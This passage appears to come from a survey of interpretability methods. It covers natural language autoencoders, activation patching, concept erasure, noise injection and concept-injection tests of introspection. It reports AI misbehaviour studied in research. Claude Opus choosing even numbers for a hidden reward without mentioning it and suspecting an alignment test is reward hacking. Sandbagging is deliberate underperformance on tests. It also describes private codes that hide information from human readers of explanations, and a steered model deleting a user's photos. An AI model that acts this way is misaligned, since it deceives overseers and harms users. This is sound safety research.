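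loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, scaled to length one, z is the explanation that the verbalizer writes for it, and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

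The loss doesn't require the explanation to be readable. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore gave both parts a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one by describing the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This stage typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

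Opus was given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what a model would be processing at that point. The verbalizer starts out by imitating these guesses.

Reinforcement learning then improves the pair. An ordinary gradient can't pass from the reconstruction error back through a choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by trial and error. In the version for open models, it writes several explanations of each activation, and the reward for each is essentially the negative of its reconstruction error. If three explanations have errors of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the update makes the first more likely, because its error is below the group's average, and the third less likely. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-started verbalizer helps keep the text readable. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression.

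The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Training an NLA takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. But the same NLA can be used on several versions of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned copies of the original models, and reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model.

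In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) uses a word swap to prove that a good reconstruction does not guarantee a true explanation. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "reward" and "penalty" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing the activation. Every reconstruction would stay the same, but the text would mislead a human reader.

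Denamganaï also describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which reconstruction training did little to correct an NLA given a warm start on implausible explanations. The NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal NLA, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

### Tests with known answers

Because of this gap, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations. They chose five settings in which they could predict some of what an activation should contain, such as user traits that can be inferred from the conversation, and checked whether the explanations revealed it. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on a set of classification tasks rose from 83% to 86%. A language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tests.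 The results therefore show that explanations become more informative with training, but not that they add anything to reading the text.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age, the period when a book was written, and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

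This suggests that the activations contain information that Qwen does not use when it answers. However, the verbalizer is a trained language model and may draw some of these inferences itself. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the explanations may add less when the model under study is more capable.

More training does not always make an NLA's explanations more informative. Across Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs, all scores improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less informative about a book's period and the techniques Qwen used in mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that the verbalizer drops useful information if other details improve the reconstruction more.

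### Looking for hidden codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader misses. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote explanations in ways that preserve their meaning but should destroy such a code. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its passages and translating it into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Summarising an explanation in two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, but a summary also leaves out ordinary information. These results are good evidence that the Claude NLAs' explanations convey information mainly through their meaning.

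However, NLAs can develop private codes. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on artificial stories and product listings, where the true content of each activation was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on some false statements. A separately trained reconstructor still responded to the true statements but was largely unaffected by these false ones, which suggests that they carried information only the original reconstructor had learned to use.

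Denamganaï ran a similar exchange on two of Anthropic's released NLAs, using each model's reconstructor to read the other's explanations. On the explanations for Qwen, Gemma's reconstructor distinguished true accounts of a conversation from false ones as well as Qwen's own did. On the explanations for Gemma, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's when the true account kept its original wording, which suggests that the two parts of Gemma's NLA share some conventions. Researchers therefore need to test each new NLA this way.

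Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared explanations with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a separate method, and generally found strong agreement. But SAE features tend to represent broad concepts, while explanations often make more specific claims. For example, an active feature for Korean history supports an explanation's topic but not its claim about which king is involved.

### The rhyme and the odd number

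Neither test shows whether the model uses the content an explanation describes. To find out, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited explanations and turned the edits into steering vectors. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus typically ended the next line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already referred to a rabbit.

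The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in this explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

Subtracting cancels most of what the two versions share and leaves the effect of the edit. The researchers then rescaled Δ to a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream only at the line break.

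When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". It may have failed because the planned rhyme depends partly on other layers or tokens, or because the reconstruction is too imprecise. The edited text also contains "mouse", so the vector may simply make that word more likely rather than change the planned rhyme.

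The second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that gave a reward of 0.2 for even ones. Opus always chose an odd number without the code, but almost always chose an even one, such as 42, when the code was present, and never mentioned the reward. According to the NLA explanations, Opus's activations represented the reward for even numbers and a suspicion that this was an alignment test.

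The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at the last character of the code's closing tag. To reduce noise, they averaged the resulting vectors over five explanations and repeated the procedure ten times. Adding the vector at that token made Opus choose odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did, and Opus still always answered with a number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captures a belief Opus holds before it chooses a number.

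Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state influences the choice but dispute that it must be a belief. The vector contains the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers carry a penalty. A representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, could respond to the vector in the same way. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment shows that the edited content can affect a decision, but it is weak evidence about how Opus usually responds to rewards.

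### Themes, details and inventions

NLA explanations often contain false details. In the rhyme experiment, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the explanations' claims against the texts. Claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about specific details, such as quotations. Most false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the explanation named a real collection of such records that the passage did not mention.

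They also compared the explanation at each text's last token with those at the preceding tokens, and found that claims appearing at several tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to check individual claims. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's researchers read explanations for their themes and look for independent evidence before they fully trust a finding.

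The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models confabulate heavily. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it, a broad category that includes any claim the text neither states nor implies. For example, when a text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the explanation correctly identified the topic as someone's real name but gave three invented names.

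Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The two studies used different models and judging methods, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but neither found that better reconstruction reduces confabulation.

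Dingeto's audit helps explain why. It replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction got appreciably worse for only about 2% of them. The true figure is probably higher, because the test is insensitive. But the reconstruction survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mainly on the gist. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the gist, so the verbalizer may be filling in details that the activation does not contain.

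Correct information can also go unrewarded. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that rules out up and down is informative, but the two remaining directions still average to zero, as all four did, so the reconstructor can't make a better guess and the explanation earns no extra reward. Their alternative rewards an explanation for helping to remove noise from the activation. If the noisy activation could be up or right, an explanation that rules out up now helps. NLAs trained this way were still useful, and their confabulation increased less.

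Bazzani and Mossing instead used a language model as a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this for the last 50 training steps made explanations substantially more accurate. When they did it throughout training, the verbalizer avoided false claims mostly by becoming vague. The judge checks claims against the text and its likely continuations. It can't check claims about the inner state of the model being explained, so it neither rewards nor penalises them.

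### Why checking the text does not validate claims about thinking

An explanation might contain both "the text concerns Korean history" and "the model suspects a test". A reader can check the first claim against the text, but there is no comparable record for checking the second. All the error rates above are for claims of the first kind.

The rates may not apply to claims about what the model is thinking. A verbalizer could be right about the topic and still add a standard phrase about suspicion to every text that resembles an exam. The phrase would look reliable because it would recur across tokens. Thematic accuracy would not show that such claims are correct either, because a verbalizer can describe the theme of a text correctly without describing what the model does with the text.

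Researchers can sometimes test a claim about a model's processing by rerunning the model under different conditions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for claims about evaluation awareness, and Denamganaï did it for claims about the influence of hints. Denamganaï had Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B answer multiple-choice questions without a chain of thought, once without a hint and once with a hint such as a professor's opinion. If the model switched to the suggested option, the hint had caused the answer. As a control, Denamganaï gave the same kind of hint for the option the model had already chosen without one. The two kinds of prompt look alike, so distinguishing them requires the run without a hint.

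A linear probe on the activation just before the answer separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model and the question set. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to wrong options, so the probe could have done well just by recognising wrong answers. Restricting the test to questions where Qwen's own answer was also wrong removes this shortcut, and the AUROC was still 0.84 for the one set reported. The NLA explanations at the same position, 465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, described the question and its topic but never mentioned a hint.

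The experiment covers one token position and one kind of influence, so explanations of activations elsewhere in the prompt might have mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing's explanations for Qwen3-8B also did not get better at revealing a hint's influence after early training. They suggest that activations may contain little information about how a model would have answered without the hint. Denamganaï's probe shows that some of this information can be present even when the explanation omits it. So if an explanation doesn't mention an influence, that is poor evidence that the influence was absent.

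Denamganaï found a similar loss of detail for claims that can be checked against the text. Qwen processed 96 conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts and made false versions by changing one or two facts in each. A second model read the NLA explanation and chose the account that fitted best. Counting ties as half, it ranked the true account above 86% of accounts of other conversations, but above only 62% of the altered versions. When given an explanation from the wrong conversation, it still ranked the true account above 56% of the altered versions, because the wording of the accounts gave some clues. The correct explanation therefore did little to help it tell true accounts from altered ones.

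### Open descriptions and direct questions

An NLA describes whatever helps with reconstruction, while an Activation Oracle answers a researcher's question. Direct questions are convenient when the researcher already has a hypothesis, but they can prompt a plausible guess. An oracle asked whether the model thinks a user is Russian can answer yes without having found anything in the activation. In one of Anthropic's audits, NLA explanations mentioned Russian before any obvious cue appeared in the prompt. This is stronger evidence because no question had suggested Russian, and a researcher would have been unlikely to ask about it.

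Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two approaches by fine-tuning NLA verbalizers on the LatentQA data, which turned them into oracles. Simple changes to the wording of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. For example, to test why the model had given a certain answer, the researchers asked for the reason in one version and asked whether the reason was an ethical concern in another. The oracles also gave confident answers that were invented. When asked about the model's answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle explained it with an unrelated story about memorable brand names. The researchers found such errors harder to recognise than those in open descriptions, because an oracle can fit its invented answer to the question.

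Some of the sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" by default. On a test for flattery of the user, the original oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83, so the oracle did distinguish the cases. The AUROC also varied much less with the wording of the question than accuracy did.

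For open-ended questions, they recommend asking several times and keeping an answer only when the samples agree. In a game where the model under study hides a secret word, this raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but discarded about four-fifths of the cases. It filters out guesses that vary between samples, but not mistakes that the oracle makes every time, such as always guessing 10 or 12 in arithmetic.

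## Changing activations and observing the effect

An activation can contain information that no later layer uses. Suppose two of its entries are both +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers use only the first. A probe could rely on only the second entry and still classify every statement correctly. Recorded activations would not show which entry the later layers use, because the two always match. A researcher could find out by reversing the sign of one entry at a time, since only the first affects the output.

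*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used this kind of intervention when it swapped "spider" for "ant". Researchers also copy activations from one prompt to another, erase a property, add random noise, or inject a concept and ask the model whether it detects anything.

### Patching between two prompts

In activation patching, the replacement activation comes from the same model's run on a different prompt. Jesse Vig and colleagues used the method in 2020 to trace gender bias through GPT-2. It works best when the two prompts match token for token except at the point of interest, as in "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Poland is". The researcher then:

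1. runs the model on the France prompt and saves its activations;
2. runs it on the Poland prompt and records the logits for "Paris" and "Warsaw";
3. runs the Poland prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one from the France run;
4. measures how far the output has moved towards "Paris".

With D for the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Warsaw", the usual measure is

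recovery = (D_patched − D_Poland) / (D_France − D_Poland)

If D is 4 on the France prompt, −4 on the Poland prompt and 2.4 after the patch, the recovery is 6.4/8, or 0.8. Repeating this across layers and tokens produces a map like this one, with made-up numbers for a 32-layer model:

| Patched token | Layer 2 | Layer 16 | Layer 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the country's name | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
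| "is" | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Patching the country's name at layer 2 is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, so full recovery is unsurprising. By layer 30, the answer depends only on the last token. The middle column is more informative because it shows that attention has started to carry information from the country's name to the last token.

The map shows where the relevant information is but not what it is. At layer 16, the activation at "is" might represent France, Paris or both. We can test this by patching the activation into "The language of Poland is". If the model then answers "French", the activation carried the country, and if it answers "Paris", it carried the finished answer.

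The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Copying an activation from the France run into the Poland run tests whether it is enough to produce "Paris", while copying the other way tests whether the model needs it. Suppose a model answers "Paris" whenever at least one of two attention heads signals France. Patching either head into the Poland run produces "Paris", but patching either one into the France run leaves the answer unchanged because the other head still signals France.

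### Erasing a concept

Patching requires a matched prompt, which is hard to write for a property like part of speech. In 2020, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced an alternative called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the probe's direction from BERT's activations, and repeated this until a new linear probe could do no better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words.

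Erasing a property from BERT's activations can mean removing many directions, which damages any model. The experiment therefore included a control that removed the same number of random directions. Erasing part of speech hurt BERT's predictions much more than the control did. Erasing phrase boundaries made almost no difference, although probes could decode them well.

The repeated removal is a blunt tool, as the made-up true and false statements used earlier to compare probes show. The logistic probe for those statements had weights (−1, 1). Here are the activations after one round of removal, and after a more precise method called LEACE:

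| Activation | Statement | Probe direction removed | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | true | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| (3, 4) | true | (3.5, 3.5) | (3, 3) |
| (5, 6) | true | (5.5, 5.5) | (5, 5) |
| (1, 0) | false | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| (3, 2) | false | (2.5, 2.5) | (3, 3) |
| (5, 4) | false | (4.5, 4.5) | (5, 5) |

After one round, both entries still average 3.5 for true statements and 2.5 for false ones, so a new probe with a threshold of 3 classifies four of the six statements correctly. A second round would remove the only remaining direction and turn every activation into (0, 0), which would also destroy the variation unrelated to truth.

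Nora Belrose and colleagues published LEACE in 2023. They proved that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any of the usual losses, exactly when all classes have the same average activation. For two classes, the smallest edit that achieves this is

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the two class averages, μ is the overall average, and the covariance matrix Σ records how the entries vary together. In the example, the formula sets the second entry equal to the first. True and false statements become identical, and the differences between 1, 3 and 5 survive.

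In real activations, an erasure can leave some of the property behind. Two classes can have the same average but a different spread, and the model's later layers are nonlinear, so they may still distinguish the classes. An erasure can also remove too much, because it removes any property that correlates with the label. If performance then falls, the loss of that other property may be the cause. Marc Canby and colleagues argued in 2025 that an intervention has to be judged by both how completely it removes the property and how much else it leaves intact.

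### Unnatural states and backup pathways

A patched or erased activation may be one that the model never produces on ordinary text, in which case its effect may reveal little about how the model processes such text. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described a version of this problem that arises when researchers patch along a single direction. Suppose the activation is (2, 0) on the France prompt and (−2, 0) on the Poland prompt. Later layers ignore the first entry and would respond to the second, but the second is 0 on both prompts.

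The difference between the two activations is (4, 0), and its part along the direction (1, 1) is (2, 2). Patching the Poland run along that direction adds (2, 2) to its activation, which becomes (0, 2). The second entry now pushes the output towards "Paris", whereas patching the whole activation would have had no effect. The patch along (1, 1) has activated a pathway that neither prompt uses, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model normally uses this direction to represent the country.

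Setting an activation to zero has a similar drawback, because zero may be far from anything the model normally computes. Researchers often replace the activation with its average over many prompts. It also helps to check that the model's output stays coherent and that a random edit of the same size does not have the same effect.

The opposite error is to conclude that a model does not use a component just because removing it changes little. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads that copy "Mary" to the output. When they disabled these heads, others that had contributed little before took over much of the copying. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a larger model the next year and called it the Hydra effect.

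If a head normally adds 3 to the logit for "Mary" and the backup heads supply 2.5 when it is missing, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.5. Holding the later components at their original values prevents them from compensating and reveals the full direct effect. Researchers can also remove a head together with its suspected backups, but they have to know which heads those are.

### What a probe reads and what changes the answer

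Even if a model uses the direction a probe has found, the features the probe weights most heavily may have little effect on the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by giving the model factual statements and telling it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. An existing type of truth probe at layer 20 still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's direction flipped the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, so the direction as a whole influences behaviour.

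The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation into 16,384 features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and is active at strength fᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

They ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by how strongly a small change in each affects the gap between the logits for "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but a small share of either list.

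Next they removed sets of 16 features and measured the effect on the model's answers and on the probe's score. The model always still answered "True" or "False":

| Features removed | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in probe score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected for their contribution to the probe's score | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.164 |
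| Most sensitive to small changes | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's score three times as much as removing those high on both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. It also shortened the activation more than twice as much, so the size of the edit does not explain why fewer answers flipped.

The top row complicates the claim in the paper's title. Alignment ignores how active a feature is. A feature with w·d = 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with w·d = 0.3 and an activity of 5 adds 1.5. The features chosen with activity taken into account changed both the probe's score and the answers most. As Tiwari and colleagues conclude, the mistake is to judge features by the probe's weights alone. The gap also narrowed when they ranked features on one half of the statements and removed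 them on the other half. Removing features high on both rankings then flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing an equal number that only the probe ranked highly flipped 8.5%.

A probe's weights can be an unstable guide in any case. Logistic probes trained with different amounts of regularisation all reached at least 98% training accuracy, but the most heavily regularised one shared only about 4 of its top 30 features with the unregularised one.

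The experiment provides less evidence about lying than its setting suggests. Gemma had instructions to answer incorrectly on a set of 800 statements. Before any edit, it answered "True" to 710 of them, and 40.3% of its answers were correct. Removing the 16 features high on both rankings did not make the model honest, as accuracy fell to 33.0%. The removal changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, so the features seem to support the answer "True".

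Larger edits can also hide effects. When the researchers removed 96 of the 126 features that were high on both rankings, the flip rate rose to 31%. Removing all 126 brought it down to 10%, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

### Noise as a test for hidden ability

Unlike the interventions above, adding random noise does not require a guess about which direction or component matters. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Cameron Tice and colleagues proposed using noise to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. They added Gaussian noise to the weights of open models, which changes the activations throughout the network, and measured the models' scores on multiple-choice tests.

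A model that sandbags, or underperforms on purpose, needs both the ability to answer and extra processing that suppresses the right answer. Tice and colleagues reasoned that moderate noise might disrupt this extra processing before it destroys the ability. An honest model should only get worse as the noise increases, while a sandbagging one might improve first. They found that noise could considerably raise the scores of models that had been told to underperform.

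A higher score is not always evidence of hidden ability, as these made-up scores on a test with four options per question show:

| Noise | Honest model (%) | Model told to underperform (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 70 | 10 |
| low | 67 | 48 |
| medium | 45 | 38 |
| high | 25 | 25 |

At the highest noise level, the second model scores 15 points more than without noise, but only because it is guessing at random. Its 48% at low noise is more informative, since guessing could not produce it. Reporting only the best result from many noise levels and random seeds would inflate the score, so a researcher should confirm it on new questions. If noise doesn't improve the score, the model may still be suppressing an ability, because the suppression may be as robust to noise as the ability is.

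Sandbagging is also easier to detect in a model told to do badly than in one trained to conceal an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute had one team train models to underperform and another try to identify them. The second team could not reliably distinguish them from ordinary models. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved ordinary models too. A noise test would be ambiguous in the same way if noise happened to correct an ordinary model's bias, such as a tendency to choose option A. Researchers have also used noise to make models reveal information they were trained to keep secret.

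### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced tests with implanted thoughts, like the one for "lightning" in the Claude lens study, to examine whether Claude models can introspect. Asking a model about its thoughts in ordinary conversation cannot settle the question, because models are trained on many human descriptions of introspection and can imitate them.

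Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what introspection is even in humans, and some consider it an illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Lindsey therefore sets functional conditions for introspection. The model's description of its state must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, and the model must not have inferred it by reading its own output. The model must also represent that it is in the state. A model that is merely more likely to say "love" could complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without representing that it is thinking about love.

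To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. In the test, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added the vector at one layer from just before the question through the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the concept and then named the concept correctly.

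Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials across 50 words, using the best injection strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the regular Claude models claimed to detect one. The 20% may be slightly optimistic because it is the best result from a search over layers and strengths, and zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Even so, the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

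The most obvious alternative explanation is that the injection makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and this did not increase the number of "yes" answers. The injection might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would let it do so. But when the prompt let the model choose a topic if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

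The explanation in the prompt seems to matter a great deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the injection raised the rate of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Random vectors also triggered detections in 9 of 100 trials, though they had to be much larger. The words the model claimed to notice in those trials, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern.

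In another experiment, the prompt did not mention injections. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had added the "bread" vector to its activations before the forced reply, it was more likely to claim that it had meant the word, and it invented a reason. Adding the vector after the reply did not have this effect, so the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activations and not only on the conversation's text. But the effect was strongest at a different layer than in the first experiment, which suggests that the model has several narrow mechanisms rather than a general ability to introspect.

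### An injected state that models do not report

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Emilio Ferrara (2026) applied a stricter version of the injection test to a direction for pain. Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg had derived this direction earlier that year by contrasting descriptions of pain with matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, and a version of Qwen2.5-7B with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to stop the model from automatically denying feelings.

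Each model did 120 neutral tasks while Ferrara added a direction to its activations. Ferrara then asked the model whether anything had changed, with the options pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. Adding the direction also changes what the model writes during the task, so the model could work out the answer by reading its own text. To check for this, Ferrara asked the same question about the same transcript with no direction added anywhere. A correct report counts as evidence of introspection only if the model does not also give it in this text-only run.

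The experiment tested six directions (pain, sadness, fear and three random ones) at four strengths, with three wordings of the question. Including text-only runs and controls, it collected 17,640 reports from each of three model versions, or 52,920 in total. The three emotions gave 108 combinations of model version, direction, strength and wording. Only two of these included a trial that the model got right with the direction present but wrong from the text alone, and each included only one. The best result for pain was 4 correct reports out of 120, compared with 3 from the text alone. The larger Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials.

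A linear probe at the token just before the report still distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy, compared with 58–77% in the text-only runs. Steering also changed behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between a button that deletes the user's photographs and one that turns on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials when steered with the pain direction, 29% with the sadness direction and none without steering. So a probe can decode a state, and the state can change what a model does, even when the model cannot report it.

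One objection is that the steering stopped before the report began, so Ferrara kept it on through the question and the answer in some runs. At about the strength used in the original pain study, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named it in 37.8%. But the same steered model also named pain in 38.3% of cases when it judged the mood of a neutral passage that it was told someone else had written. The steering was therefore probably affecting any answer about emotion.

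"Pain" may also be the wrong name for the direction. In 160 short completions of "I feel:", Llama never used a word for physical pain, but under this direction it often called itself guilty or stupid. If the direction doesn't make a model more likely to say "pain", the model might fail the naming test even if it has some access to its state. But a wrong name would not explain why the models so rarely reported any change. Only one of the 108 combinations had significantly more such reports with the direction present than from the text alone, and the difference there was 8 trials in 120.

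Ferrara then tested more directions and looked at the probabilities of the options instead of the answers. In Qwen, injecting the direction for joy, calm, the ocean or music raised the probability of the matching option more often than chance would predict. The effect rarely changed the answer, and it did not appear for pain or sadness.

### Introspection or something simpler

A model may detect a change to its activations without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into earlier parts of the context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied the injections, but the logit lens showed signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. When the researchers added an explanation of how introspection in language models might work, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. The model's choice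 among nine concepts also carried more information about the injected one, rising from 0.61 to 1.05 bits out of a possible 3.17.

Explanations that were vague, poetic or wrong about the mechanism had a similar effect to a correct one, according to a blog post on the same work, *latent introspection and other open source introspection*. The model was therefore probably not following the explanation as instructions for examining its own activations. The prompt may instead have made "yes" an acceptable answer, which let an existing signal affect the output.

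Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found evidence that training suppresses such reports. In their experiments, models detected injections under many prompts with no false alarms, and did best when speaking as a trained assistant. Ablating the directions responsible for refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. If the ablation had only made the models more likely to say "yes", both rates should have risen by similar amounts. They traced the default "no" to a set of features that can be switched off by other features that respond to the injection.

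Training can also produce the ability. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that detected 1.2% of injections before fine-tuning and detected them reliably afterwards, even though the researchers added each concept at only one token. Ferrara likewise trained models to name injected emotions, which they did with 100% accuracy on new tasks. But a Qwen model trained on six directions named five new ones correctly in only 0–6% of trials, and called sadness "pain" every time. It had learned to recognise particular vectors, which is not much evidence that it could introspect before training.

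For some smaller models, simpler explanations are enough. Ferrara cites evidence that a general shift towards "yes" can explain apparent detection in Llama-3.1-8B. *Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post on several open models, compares how an injection affects answers to the introspection question and to unrelated factual questions, and concludes that the models do not meet the conditions for introspection. Size alone does not seem to help. *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports no successes on a 405-billion-parameter model, even after a search over layers and strengths. To succeed, the model had to detect the injection and name the concept in the same trial. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that large open models often detect the injection but fail to name the concept.

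Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model can correctly detect a change to its activations without introspecting. They say a test of introspection must be impossible to solve from the input alone and must require the model to represent its own representations. They re-examined an experiment in which models predict labels derived from their hidden states, and found that classifiers with access only to the input did just as well. In injection tests, models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from an unusual change to the prompt. A model may therefore pass such a test by detecting that something is unusual, without identifying whether the change is internal.

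Anomaly detection fits the trials in which Opus 4.1 detected a random vector but could not describe it. It does not fully explain the trials in which Opus named the right concept, because an anomaly detector alone would not identify the concept. Lindsey answers that naming is easy once the model has detected a disturbance, because steering already makes the model likely to mention the concept. On this account, the model would need two ordinary mechanisms, one for detecting anomalies and one for producing likely words, and neither would have to represent the thought as the model's own.

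*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 4, 2026) reviews a year of such experiments and reruns the main designs on a wide range of models. It also examines how far a trained habit of denying mental states affects the answers, and how much of the data can be accounted for by explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results messy and finds that these other factors explain much of what looks like introspection in open models. Outsiders cannot run the same tests on the activations of the Claude models that did best, so Shiller argues that it is up to researchers with access to show that those models are different.

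## Crafted inputs and what they reveal

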